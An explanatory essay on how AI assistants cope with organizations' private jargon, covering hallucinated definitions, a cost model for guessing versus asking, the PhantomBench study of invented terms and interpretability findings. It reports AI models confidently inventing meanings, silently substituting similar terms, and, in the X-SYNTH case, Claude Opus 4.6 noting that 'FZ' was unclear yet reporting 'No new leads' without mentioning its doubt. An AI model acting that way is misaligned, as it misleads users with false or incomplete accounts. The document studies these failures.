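# How AI assistants should handle an organization's private jargon

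## What private terms are and why a model cannot know them

Most organizations have their own vocabulary. Staff shorten the names of reports, give projects code names, and use ordinary words in senses an outsider would miss. People use these terms with AI assistants because they type to them much as they would to a colleague. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learned to produce text from a very large body of mostly public writing. That writing rarely explains what one company's staff mean by their abbreviations.

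The request "ask Todd to do the PSR for Oracle" comes from Anthropic's *Productivity*, the web page of a plug-in that gives the company's assistant, Claude, a memory for a user's colleagues and terms. A model without that memory can still work out that somebody named Todd should produce something called the PSR, and that it has to do with Oracle. It cannot tell which Todd is meant. PSR has several public meanings, including "project status report" and the prefix astronomers put before the catalogue numbers of pulsars, and the office setting favors the first. Oracle seems easy to identify because a famous software company has that name.

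Anthropic's *Memory Management*, the instruction file behind the plug-in, gives the intended reading. Todd is Todd Martinez, the finance lead. The PSR is the Pipeline Status Report, a weekly sales document. Oracle is a $2.3 million deal with Oracle Systems, "not the company". So the office reading of PSR was close but wrong. An assistant that also misread Oracle, the easiest-looking word, as the company might address an internal sales report to the customer.

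### Three kinds of private term

A private term is a word, acronym or code name whose meaning only one organization sets. Some private terms are opaque, which means that their form gives no usable clue to their meaning. *X-SYNTH* (2026), a study of how software can infer workplace context from records of what employees do, gives the example of the sales abbreviation "FZ". It stood for "Formal Zone", but even the expansion doesn't help an outsider, because the sellers used it to mean filing a record of a new business opportunity. Most code names are also opaque, such as "Phoenix", which stands for a database migration in Anthropic's file.

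Other private terms are private senses, which are an organization's own meanings for words that also have public ones. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, a position paper on business AI (Avini and Trez, 2026), gives the example of a "qualified opportunity". Any sales textbook can explain the phrase in general, but it won't contain a given firm's test for which prospects count. "Committed pipeline", the amount a sales team expects to close from its open deals, is similar because each company calculates it by its own method.

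Other names look descriptive but mislead. *JARGES* (Daly and Hederman, 2025) collects examples from a large university where the "forum" is a place to eat and "Botany Bay" is a residential square. Readers who do not know the university can see that an opaque term is unfamiliar, but with names like these they will probably not notice that they are missing anything. The same is true of most private senses.

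Software also has difficulty recognizing jargon. Daly and Hederman built a detector that compares how prominent a word is in the university's documents with how prominent it is in general English, and treats a large difference as a sign of jargon. This method easily catches "SCSS", the initials of a school within the university. It missed "Hilary", the name of the January-to-April term, because the word is about as prominent in ordinary text, where it is a person's name. The detector's list included 53 of the 126 terms in the university's own jargon guide, but it was limited to words that people had typed into the university's search engine.

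The line between private and public terms is slightly blurred. The same study counts "Blackboard" as jargon because the university uses it for its online learning system, but Blackboard is a commercial product with public documentation, and Oxford also has a Hilary term. A model may well have learned both. Whether a term is private depends on where its meaning is written down, and universities publish many of their terms' meanings on the web.

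Specialist jargon, such as medical or engineering vocabulary, can baffle a newcomer as much as private terms do, but a model can learn it because specialists publish. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) tested whether a small general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B, could choose the right definition of a medical term from five options after seeing the term in a passage from a patient's record. The model was right on 76.1% of 1,495 items, where guessing would score 20%. A version with extra medical training scored 74.1%, so ordinary training had already supplied most of what the test required, including the clinical senses of common words (such as "tears" in a muscle). A model has no comparable body of text from which to learn what PSR means to Todd.

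### Where a meaning can come from, and what an assistant can do

An assistant has four places to get the meaning of a term: its training, the conversation, a search, and a person.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can recall without consulting a document. This knowledge is fixed once training ends, which the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists among the causes of false answers. It would therefore not include a term that a team coined last month, even if the team had published it. The model can also use whatever is already in the conversation, such as the company's standing instructions, an email the user pasted in, or an explanation from ten minutes ago. If the pasted email contains the phrase "Pipeline Status Report (PSR)", the model can see what PSR stands for.

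Searching usually means retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system searches a collection of documents for passages that seem relevant to the user's question and adds them to the text the model reads before it answers. The model then works from those passages as well as its parametric knowledge. *Position* (2026), a paper on business uses of AI, argues that companies should keep their knowledge in outside stores like these, which people can inspect and update, and should not treat the model as a complete record of it. Avini and Trez point out that RAG depends on the files. Fifty documents may use "PSR" without any of them defining it, because everyone who wrote them already knew what it meant.

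*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much unwritten facts matter. It tested AI agents, meaning models that can operate other software, on the records of a simulated company. When the question or a company document stated every rule the answer needed, the four strongest models each got between 22 and 25 of 27 questions right. Eight further questions each depended on a fact that no document stated. On these, the best agent succeeded in 18 of 24 attempts, and four of the six models never succeeded in more than 6. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing facts alone. The test was also a fairly mild version of the problem, because those facts had left traces elsewhere, such as a remark on a recorded call, whereas a private term may have left none that the assistant can reach.

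The remaining source is a person, normally the user, who is often the best source but sometimes a poor one. Daly and Hederman start by observing that newcomers struggle with internal vocabulary themselves, and a new employee who pastes in a manager's message may be asking because they don't know the term.

An assistant that doesn't know what a term means can respond in five ways. It can answer as though the meaning were settled, make a flagged guess ("PSR might be a project status report, but I am guessing"), search, ask, or abstain, which means declining to answer and saying that it lacks the information. Searching and asking are ways to get more information, so the assistant must still follow them with one of the other three.

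Flagging a guess matters in practice because the user can correct a flagged "project status report" in a few seconds, while an unflagged one may already be in a message to Todd. According to *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), most research on false answers checks only whether the output is correct, and so does not distinguish confident errors from errors expressed with doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) hypothesizes that models facing a missing reference will usually guess without indicating in their wording that they are guessing.

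### Why a private term differs from an obscure fact

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact without support from its knowledge or its documents, even if the statement is a lucky guess. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) identifies the training objective as the most basic cause. Training rewards a plausible continuation of the text, and when the model has no answer, the most plausible continuation is still fluent and confident.

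A model that doesn't know what an acronym means may guess. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) describes a lecture in which an older Claude model answered "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau". A wrong guess can also affect the rest of an answer. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about research papers that expanded the "BVI" in "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of Blade Vortex Interaction, then discussed the wrong physics in a way that might have convinced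 a non-expert.

PGGB and BVI are obscure but public, so they pose a different problem from PSR, despite the resemblance. A web search would show that PGGB is the Production Guild of Great Britain. More training would help as well. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that after its first stage of training a model should hallucinate at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By contrast, models rarely miss the capitals of countries, which appear many times. Adding public text can turn a fact that appears once into one that appears ten times, but a private term won't appear at all, however much the developer adds.

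A private term such as PSR may also mean different things at different companies, so training cannot supply a single correct meaning. If one firm's glossary leaked onto the web and a model learned it, the model would have one more possible meaning but still could not tell whose glossary applied to a given request. A company can train a model on its own files, which Avini and Trez regard as a partial remedy, but this requires private text in which someone has already written down the definition.

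A cautious model can make a different mistake and reply that no such term exists. This reply has no better support than an invented definition, though it sounds more careful. If a model has never encountered a supposed European capital, that is strong evidence that the capital doesn't exist, because a real one would have appeared many times in the training text. But a private term like PSR would be missing from the training text whether or not it was real, so its absence is almost no evidence either way. The user has just used the term as though it meant something, which is some evidence that it exists.

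The assistant can therefore accurately say that PSR may well be a term in the user's organization, but that it does not have the definition. If it has searched for one, it can add where it looked.

### When a guess is worth making

An assistant can still reasonably guess sometimes, because some guesses are good and asking about every abbreviation would be tiresome. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, ranks errors as worse than abstentions. Whether to guess depends on how much worse an error is, which a ranking doesn't specify.

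So put numbers on it. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, let abstaining earn 0, and let a wrong answer cost L points. If the assistant's best reading has probability p of being right, then answering is worth, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p).

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L / (1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models this threshold as part of a test question. The underlying idea goes back at least to 1970, when C. K. Chow analyzed machines that may reject a pattern instead of classifying it. With L = 1, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with L = 9 it needs 90%. With L = 0, any guess is worth making. Most tests of language models in effect use L = 0, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as an error. RAG does not remove that incentive. *Why Language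 Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, observes that such grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to turn up a confident answer.

Suppose the assistant's best guess for "PSR" is "project status report", this guess is 30% likely to be right, and L = 1. Answering then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than abstaining. The assistant can also ask. Suppose the interruption takes 0.2 points off the score, the user knows the answer 95% of the time, and the assistant abstains if the user does not know. Asking then has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75. These figures are illustrative, but the gap between −0.4 and 0.75 is wide enough that asking would still score higher after fairly large changes to them.

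Asking also raises the bar for answering outright. With the same user and the same cost of interruption, the thresholds come out as follows.

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answering beats abstaining if p is above | Answering beats asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 75% | about 94% |
| 9 | 90% | 97.5% |

If the user is instead a new employee with only a 10% chance of knowing what PSR means, asking is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the assistant does better to abstain or search first. A quick search is often worthwhile even with a knowledgeable user. If searching carries a penalty of 0.05 and finds the right definition half the time, searching first and asking only if that fails is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.825, slightly more than the 0.75 for asking straight away.

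Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three outcomes leave out guesses flagged with phrases like "I would guess". One way to include them is to give a flagged error a smaller penalty. If the penalty is 0.2, because the user will probably catch the error, the 30% guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16, which is better than silence when there is nobody to ask.

The right value of L depends on how the answer will be used. Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up acronym does less harm than a false figure for an elevator's capacity. That seems right for a trivia question, but less clearly so when the acronym is part of an instruction the assistant is about to carry out, or is a drug abbreviation on a hospital ward.

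The harder quantity to obtain is p. The rule works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Models are often poorly calibrated. When Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions and told them how answers would be scored, all four scored below zero at penalties equivalent to L = 3 and L = 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Specialist training does not necessarily help. In Keng and Sun's comparison, the medical model was more overconfident than the general one.

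Private senses make this worse, because a model can be well calibrated on public text and badly calibrated inside one company. Its confidence about "PSR" should be low, so under the rule it asks. But it might reasonably be 95% confident that "Oracle" means the software company, as it usually does in a business message. With L = 1, answering then appears to be worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, more than the 0.75 for asking, so the assistant answers about the software company when the user meant the company's private sense of the word.

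## PhantomBench, a test built from invented terms

An assistant will ask about "PSR" only if it has low confidence in its own reading. To test whether models avoid guessing at terms they cannot know, researchers need terms that are missing from the training text. Real private terms are hard to collect because companies rarely share them, and a published test would make them public. Invented terms avoid both problems. For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 terms and names that, as far as they could establish, nobody uses, and asked 23 models about them.

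### How Jung and Gonen built the test

PhantomBench builds its invented terms from real vocabulary in 17 categories, including medical terms, Wikipedia's science glossaries, legal terms and lists of events. A program keeps a pool of words from the real terms and adds blends to it. It makes each blend by cutting two real words at a common prefix or suffix and joining the front of one to the back of the other, so "enteric" (to do with the gut) and "macromolecule" give "entermolecule". The program then replaces half the words of a real term with words from the pool. For example, replacing "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" can give "entermolecule chemistry", which sounds like something a chemist might study.

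PhantomBench uses a different method to invent names of particular things, such as conferences and elections. The program takes a pattern that recurs in real names, such as "Methods in", and adds a less common phrase. One result is the imaginary conference "Methods in Intelligent Human".

Some of these combinations are real. The program produced 109,573 candidates, and Jung and Gonen searched for each one in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents with more than 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They discarded the 31,001 candidates that appeared at least once, then removed some of the names that shared a pattern. That left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names. A few real ones probably survived, since Dolma stops in 2023. A Gemini model with web search flagged 4.6% of a sample of 2,260 as existing, but removing those hardly changed the results.

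Each model was asked four questions about a term: whether it exists, what it means, when it originated and where. A second model then judged whether each reply abstained. On a sample of 120 replies, this second model agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Any reply that did not abstain counted as a hallucination, because an invented term such as "entermolecule chemistry" has no real meaning or origin to report. Scoring therefore doesn't require an answer key.

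PhantomBench defines abstaining broadly. A model abstains if it admits ignorance, suggests that the user made a typo, asks for context, or guesses from the parts of the word and makes clear that it is guessing. Replies that treat the term as real but decline to give the date or place also count. A high abstention score can therefore include many flagged guesses and clarifying questions.

### Asking whether a term exists and asking what it means

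Six widely used small models answered questions about the full set. On average, they hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about whether a term or name exists and on 33.4% of the questions about what it means. Gemma 3 12B did far worse than the others, but without it the averages would still be about 10% and 23%.

The gap was wider for some other models, which answered questions about a sample of 1,060 invented terms and 1,200 invented names. These are the hallucination rates for the terms:

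| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% |

When asked what an invented term meant, Gemini 3.6 Flash defined it about two times out of five, even though it rarely classified such terms as real when asked whether they existed.

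Jung and Gonen attribute the difference to presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted without stating it. "When did we move the PSR to Fridays?" presupposes that there is a PSR and that somebody moved it. Answering "last spring" or "I forget" accepts both assumptions, and a listener who doubts them has to challenge the question instead of answering it. "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?" likewise presupposes that the term exists, whereas "Does the term exist?" does not.

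Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a similar test. Anthropic paired a direct question about whether economists use the Yoshimura-Brecht coefficients, which don't exist, with a question about how to adapt them for developing economies. The aim was to find models that denied the coefficients existed when asked directly but went along with them when the question assumed they did. Anthropic suggests that a model may do this to please the user, or because it assumes the user is right and overrides its own judgment. At work, the user is usually right that the term exists, and the model's mistake is to invent a meaning for it.

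The strength of the presupposition seems to matter too. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models with questions about false claims at five levels of presupposition. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, was right 72.7% of the time at the lowest level and 15.5% at the highest. A request such as "ask Todd to do the PSR" arguably presupposes more than a question about what PSR means, because it assumes both parties already know the meaning.

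Presupposition can't fully explain PhantomBench's gap, however. "When did the term originate?" also presupposes that the term exists, but the six models hallucinated on only about 22% of the date questions. On the sampled terms, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated less often about dates (0.9%) than about existence (14.3%). Jung and Gonen suggest that a date has to be specific, while a definition can be almost anything that sounds right. The scoring probably also lowers the date figure, since a model that accepts the term but says it has no recorded date counts as abstaining.

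A developer might try to use the gap by making the model check whether a term exists before it answers. This could catch strange-looking terms, but *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that direct checks were much weaker on ordinary questions. In its test, models rated whether 1,000 real Reddit questions were sound, half of which rested on a false presupposition. Qwen2.5-7B rated nearly all of them as sound, with an average of 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for the faulty ones.

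The same check would do little for private senses. A model could correctly confirm that "active customer" is a real term and then apply the wrong definition. For an opaque term, whose existence is seldom in doubt, it would be more useful to check whether anything in the conversation or the company's files defines it.

### Larger, reasoning and specialized models

Some larger models hallucinated more about the meaning of invented terms than smaller models in the same family. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate fell from 22.8% for the smallest version (1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 8.0% for the 14-billion version, then rose to 13.7% for the 32-billion one. Llama's 70-billion model had a rate of 50.9%, nearly twice that of its 8-billion model. This may be partly because a larger model has more related material from which to build a plausible definition,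 but the test doesn't establish the cause.

Newer models were not reliably better either. The three Gemini Flash models in the table got worse on meaning with each release. Gemini was also the only proprietary family that Jung and Gonen tested, so their results don't show how other companies' leading models would do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model abstained less often than its predecessor on factual questions with no documents to consult, giving both more correct and more incorrect answers. Answering more often is reasonable for public facts but bad for private terms, where the extra attempts have almost no chance of being right.

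The evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, is harder to interpret. Jung and Gonen report that these models hallucinated more than ordinary ones, and they cite a finding from AbstentionBench, an earlier test of unanswerable questions, that training for reasoning makes models worse at declining to answer. But Jung and Gonen compared different model families, and none of the reasoning models hallucinated as much as Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model.

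Within a single model, more reasoning helped. GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated on 54.8% of the questions about what terms mean at its low reasoning setting and on 41.0% at its medium setting. The 41.0% excludes about a fifth of the questions, which the medium setting left unfinished because the model ran out of room. If every unfinished reply had been a hallucination, the rate would have been about 52.5%, still slightly lower than at the low setting. The improvement may not hold for dates and places, where half to three quarters of the replies about terms were unfinished.

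Other tests give mixed results on whether reasoning helps. Anthropic found that letting its models think first made them more consistent on the paired questions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, thinking raised Qwen 3 8B from 36.5% to 55.2% correct at the highest level of presupposition. But Arena, which runs public rankings of AI models, reports that turning reasoning on made several model families less likely to object to the questions in BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions built from real professional vocabulary. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches a model to solve whatever problem it receives, so the extra effort goes into constructing an answer.

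BullshitBench also provides some evidence that developers can train this behavior. Models clearly pushed back on between 2% (GPT-4o-mini) and 91% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the questions, and model size explained only part of the difference. But a model that has learned to challenge odd vocabulary could well challenge an employee who is using a legitimate internal term, and BullshitBench would not detect this because every question in it deserved an objection.

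Specialist training had no consistent effect on hallucination rates. Over the four basic questions, Google's MedGemma 4B hallucinated about invented medical terms 47.2% of the time, against 90.1% for Gemma 3 4B, the general model Jung and Gonen compared it with. BioMistral, another medical model, did worse than its base model (76.0% against 66.8%), as did SaulLM, a legal model, on invented legal terms (89.7% against 63.8%). Training a model on a company's files may therefore not make it better at noticing terms the files don't explain. Fluency in a field's vocabulary may just make it easier for the model to say something convincing about a term that sounds as if it belongs there.

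### What the abstention score leaves out

A reply that abstains can still mislead. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that had counted as abstentions and found 23 that made specific claims about related things. Eleven of those 23, or 17.2% of all 64, contained something false or non-existent. For instance, when asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, but then mentioned a 2017 train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had briefly grounded a Delta plane, which was also a hallucination. The sample is small, so the 17.2% is a rough figure. A user who has just read an admission of ignorance may be less likely to doubt the claims that follow.

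Some models score well partly because they abstain often in general. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest hallucination rates over the whole test, at 7.3% and 9.1%, but they and Qwen 3 8B also tended to abstain more often on common, real concepts. At work, people would soon tire of an assistant that claimed not to know ordinary business words. This over-abstention may be a little less of a problem than it looks, because many of the abstentions on common concepts came from models that accepted the concept but declined to answer a question that hardly applied to it, such as where a general idea was discovered.

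Silent substitution, where the model explains a similar real term instead of the user's and doesn't mention the swap, is harder to spot. A model asked about "deathinducing excitation" might describe the death-inducing signaling complex, a group of proteins involved in cell death. This is difficult to score because the explanation could be entirely accurate, so it isn't clearly a fabrication. But it answers a different question, and the user probably won't notice.

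Jung and Gonen could measure only the harmless swaps, in which the model corrects a term's spelling ("constantflow element" becomes "constant flow element"). They estimate that reclassifying those cases would lower the hallucination rate by at most 0.45 percentage points. They could not measure swaps to a different concept because their attempts to detect them automatically produced too many false alarms.

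Silent substitution could do a lot of damage inside a company, where many terms resemble each other. If a manager asks how much of the "committed pipeline" closes this quarter and the assistant answers about the whole sales pipeline, the reply would be fluent and on topic, and could quote real figures. Only someone who knew that the firm distinguishes the two would catch the error.

### From invented terms to private ones

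PhantomBench was not designed to test company jargon, so its relevance depends on whether models treat private terms like invented ones. The best evidence that they do comes from a comparison with rare real terms, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented, rare and common concepts across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. Abstention rates for invented and rare concepts had a correlation of 0.777, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. The correlation for invented and common concepts was 0.306. If the first correlation arose only because some models abstain more than others on everything, the second should have been high too.

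When the models abstained, they also used much the same mix of responses for invented and rare concepts, such as admitting ignorance or asking for context. On a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no overlap), the median distance was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

Because a private term with a new form never appears in the public text, it should resemble an invented term at least as closely as a rare public term does. The model has no way to distinguish, from the word alone, a term coined by a researcher's program from one coined by a sales team. If a company named a project "Entermolecule Chemistry" tomorrow, today's models would give its employees the same replies they gave in the test.

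Those replies would deserve different marks, however, because the term would now exist.

| Reply | In PhantomBench | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that is a real term" | Hallucination | True, though the model had no grounds for it |
| "There is no such term" | Correct | Wrong |
| A confident invented definition | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "I don't have a definition for that. Where did you see it?" | Correct | Correct |

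The results on existence questions are therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle private jargon. If Gemini 3.6 Flash reached its low rate of 6.3% by flatly denying that the terms exist, it would be wrong about nearly every private term an employee asked about. The results on meaning questions are a better guide, because inventing a definition is bad whether the term is made up or private. Even on those questions, PhantomBench gives a denial the same credit as "I don't know", so the hallucination rate is best read as a lower limit on how often a model would mislead an employee about private terms.

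PhantomBench is also limited to standing in for private terms whose form is new, because its filter removed every candidate that appeared in the corpus. The filter would have removed "PSR", "Phoenix", "Oracle" and "active customer", along with most of the private terms that people use at work, since companies generally reuse existing words and letters.

Reused forms are probably harder for models. Even among invented terms, models hallucinated somewhat more on those that looked more like real ones. The correlations were only about 0.2, but their direction was the same in all seven models checked. Familiarity appears to make models less likely to hold back. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found that, among equally coherent unsupported premises, models adopted the ones they could use to reach an answer. "Project status report" is usable in this way because it lets the assistant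 draft the message to Todd.

A question at work also comes with context, such as an email thread, while PhantomBench asks about each term on its own. The context may help, but it may equally make a bad guess look better supported than it is.

### Whether a web search solves the problem

Current chatbots can search the web, and Jung and Gonen accept that this often helps with invented terms, probably because the search returns nothing and the model infers that the term may not exist. But they argue that models may still hallucinate about rare terms that return a few matches, that search may work less well in languages other than English, and that some organizations can't let a model search the web at all because of privacy, security or cost. Hospitals and national security agencies are among the most likely to have such restrictions, and mistakes there are especially serious.

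Search does not always produce the hint, either. In April 2025, Willison (2025) made up the phrase "a swan won't prevent a hurricane", searched Google for it with the word "meaning" added, and got a confident explanation from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google told Android Authority (2025) that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems try to find the most relevant results in the limited web content available. That is sensible for a search engine, but a model can then receive loosely related pages when no results would have been more useful. The example is old for these products, and adding "meaning" to the search presupposed that the phrase had a meaning.

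The web is the wrong place to look up private terms. A search for a newly coined code name may well return nothing, and typing the name into a public search engine could disclose a secret. A search for "PSR" returns plenty of well-sourced definitions, but not the organization's own meaning, Pipeline Status Report.

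## An unexplained abbreviation in an email, noticed but not reported

PhantomBench measures how often models treat an invented term as real. A model can also notice that it doesn't know a term, invent nothing, and still mislead the user. *X-SYNTH*, the source of the "FZ" example, contains such a case.

At 17:38 a salesperson called Kev received an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO" and a contract attached. Claude Opus 4.6 had a record of Kev's computer activity, including this email, and was asked to propose any new business opportunities he should file in the company's sales platform. In its reasoning, the model followed the customer's account and the email thread correctly, but noted that both abbreviations were unclear. FZ could be a document type, a system or a step in a process, and PO could mean purchase order, project owner or something specific to the team.

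Its output was "No new leads or business opportunities are to be filed." The email was an instruction to file one.

### Why "no leads" is worse than a question

"No leads" was a false claim about Kev's afternoon. It looks cautious because it contains no proposals, but it isn't an abstention because it omits that something was unclear. Kev couldn't distinguish it from the "no leads" that the model would correctly output after an afternoon of routine work.

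The assistant's output gave Kev a reason not to look at Kumar's email. Kev could have answered a question about FZ in a few seconds. Even a line such as "I could not interpret Kumar's email about creating an FZ" would have directed Kev to the right message.

In the study, a seller would have learned almost nothing from such a "no leads" output. Of the 302 test cases, 210 contained a real opportunity. Working alone, Opus found 20 of these and proposed 50 opportunities that did not exist. If it made at most one proposal per case, it proposed nothing in 232 cases. Between 140 and 190 of those (60% to 82%) contained an opportunity, compared with 70% of all cases.

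The design of the task probably contributed. Each system had to return zero or more proposed opportunities, so it returned zero both when the model could not interpret an email and when the afternoon was uneventful. A developer could avoid this fairly easily by adding a field for terms the model could not interpret.

### Working out "FZ" from 47 earlier interactions

The Workfabric AI researchers built a system that did interpret the email. It records which applications an employee uses, what text is on the screen, and what the employee does and for how long. From these records it builds a rolling profile of each person, including the kinds of work they attend to and how the past few days differ from their usual pattern.

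When a request arrives, a small neural network uses the profile to choose among seven measures of importance. One gives higher scores to items the person spent a long time on, another to items they kept returning to, and another to items they should have opened but did not. The system multiplies each item's importance score by a score for how well its content matches the request, then passes the highest-ranked items to a language model.

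For Kev, the system inferred from 47 earlier interactions that FZ meant "Formal Zone", the sales platform's term for a new opportunity record. It used Kev's earlier exchanges with Kumar, who had sent the email, to infer that PO meant purchase order. It recommended filing a new opportunity with the details from the attached contract. *X-SYNTH* does not reproduce the 47 interactions, but they may show Kev opening the filing screen after receiving similar emails.

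The researchers tested the system on 25 working days of records from each of five salespeople and managers at one large company. For each opportunity someone had filed, they removed the filing and checked whether a model could propose it from the earlier records.

| Setup | Real opportunities found (of 210) | False proposals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini with the system | 120 | 6 |
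| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 20 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with the system | 130 | 30 |

With the system, GPT-4o mini found six times as many opportunities as Opus did alone, even though it is a much weaker model. This suggests that Opus mainly lacked information rather than ability.

It is less clear that the improvement came from the system's way of choosing information. In another of the study's examples, Opus saw one day of records while the system could use four days. A useful comparison would have given Opus the same history by simpler means, such as a keyword search for "FZ" in Kev's old emails. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to company vocabulary, but they don't report how many of the 110 extra opportunities depended on a private term.

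One headline figure is also wrong. The study's abstract reports that the system cut the false lead rate from 90.5% to 18.8%. The 18.8% is the share of the system's proposals that were false (30 of 160), but the 90.5% is the share of real opportunities that Opus alone missed. The share of false proposals for Opus alone was 71% (50 of 70), so the improvement is still large.

Nobody scored the inferred meanings separately, so the results don't show how often the system reads a term correctly. The system learns what tends to happen around a term, which can differ from what the term means. If Kev always checked a customer's credit before filing, the system might conclude that FZ was the credit check. It could also misread "PO", because Kumar may use it for purchase orders while a project manager at the same company uses it for project owners. If a team changes what a term means, the older interactions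 will outnumber the newer ones for a while, so the system may keep using the old meaning.

The system would also struggle to help a new employee, who has no earlier interactions for it to learn from. Even the best evidence, such as a glossary page that defines FZ, would probably rank low if Kev had opened it only once, since most of the seven measures depend on what the person has paid attention to. At least the recommendation to Kev spelled out "Formal Zone (FZ)", so he could have caught a wrong reading before filing anything.

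### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

Opus did at least notice that FZ was unfamiliar. Some research helps explain how this might happen by looking for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a recognizable concept.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, used to answer questions about people. Asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, the model replied that it could not find a record of such a person. The researchers attributed this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that seemed to be active by default whenever the model responded to a user. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features associated with known people and known answers suppressed that group, and the model answered "Basketball".

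If this is right, the model tends to decline by default, and recognizing a name removes that tendency. The researchers tested the idea by strengthening the known-answer features during the Batkin question, and the model then named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Other interventions supported the idea less well. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong to have any effect, so the researchers have probably found only part of the mechanism.

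In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of name.

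Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a player who didn't exist. The effects were weaker in the other two models.

The model was less reliable when asked directly about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned toward "yes" even for names it did not know. The features did influence these replies somewhat, since strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model lean less toward "yes" for names it knew.

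These findings could mean that an assistant is more likely to miss a private meaning when the word itself is familiar, because a familiar word may switch off the caution that an unfamiliar one leaves on. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's study. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked about a less famous researcher, it declined. Several of the known-answer features were active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline there too. It seems to have recognized his name and answered as though it also knew his papers.

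"Oracle" in a message about the PSR could have the same effect. The model has plenty of information about the software company, but none of it shows that Todd's colleagues use the word for a deal. The private use is also spelled exactly like the public one, whereas "20 Angry Men", which activated the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B, differs from a famous film title by one number.

This is an extrapolation, because neither study tested abbreviations or private meanings, and both used small models from 2024. Nobody has traced what happened inside Opus when it read "FZ".

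### Noticing that something is missing, then answering anyway

Several studies have found the same gap between a model's reasoning and its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models on math problems that lacked essential information. One problem asks for the value of [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)] without defining ⊗, so a model faces much the same difficulty as it does with "Create FZ for PO".

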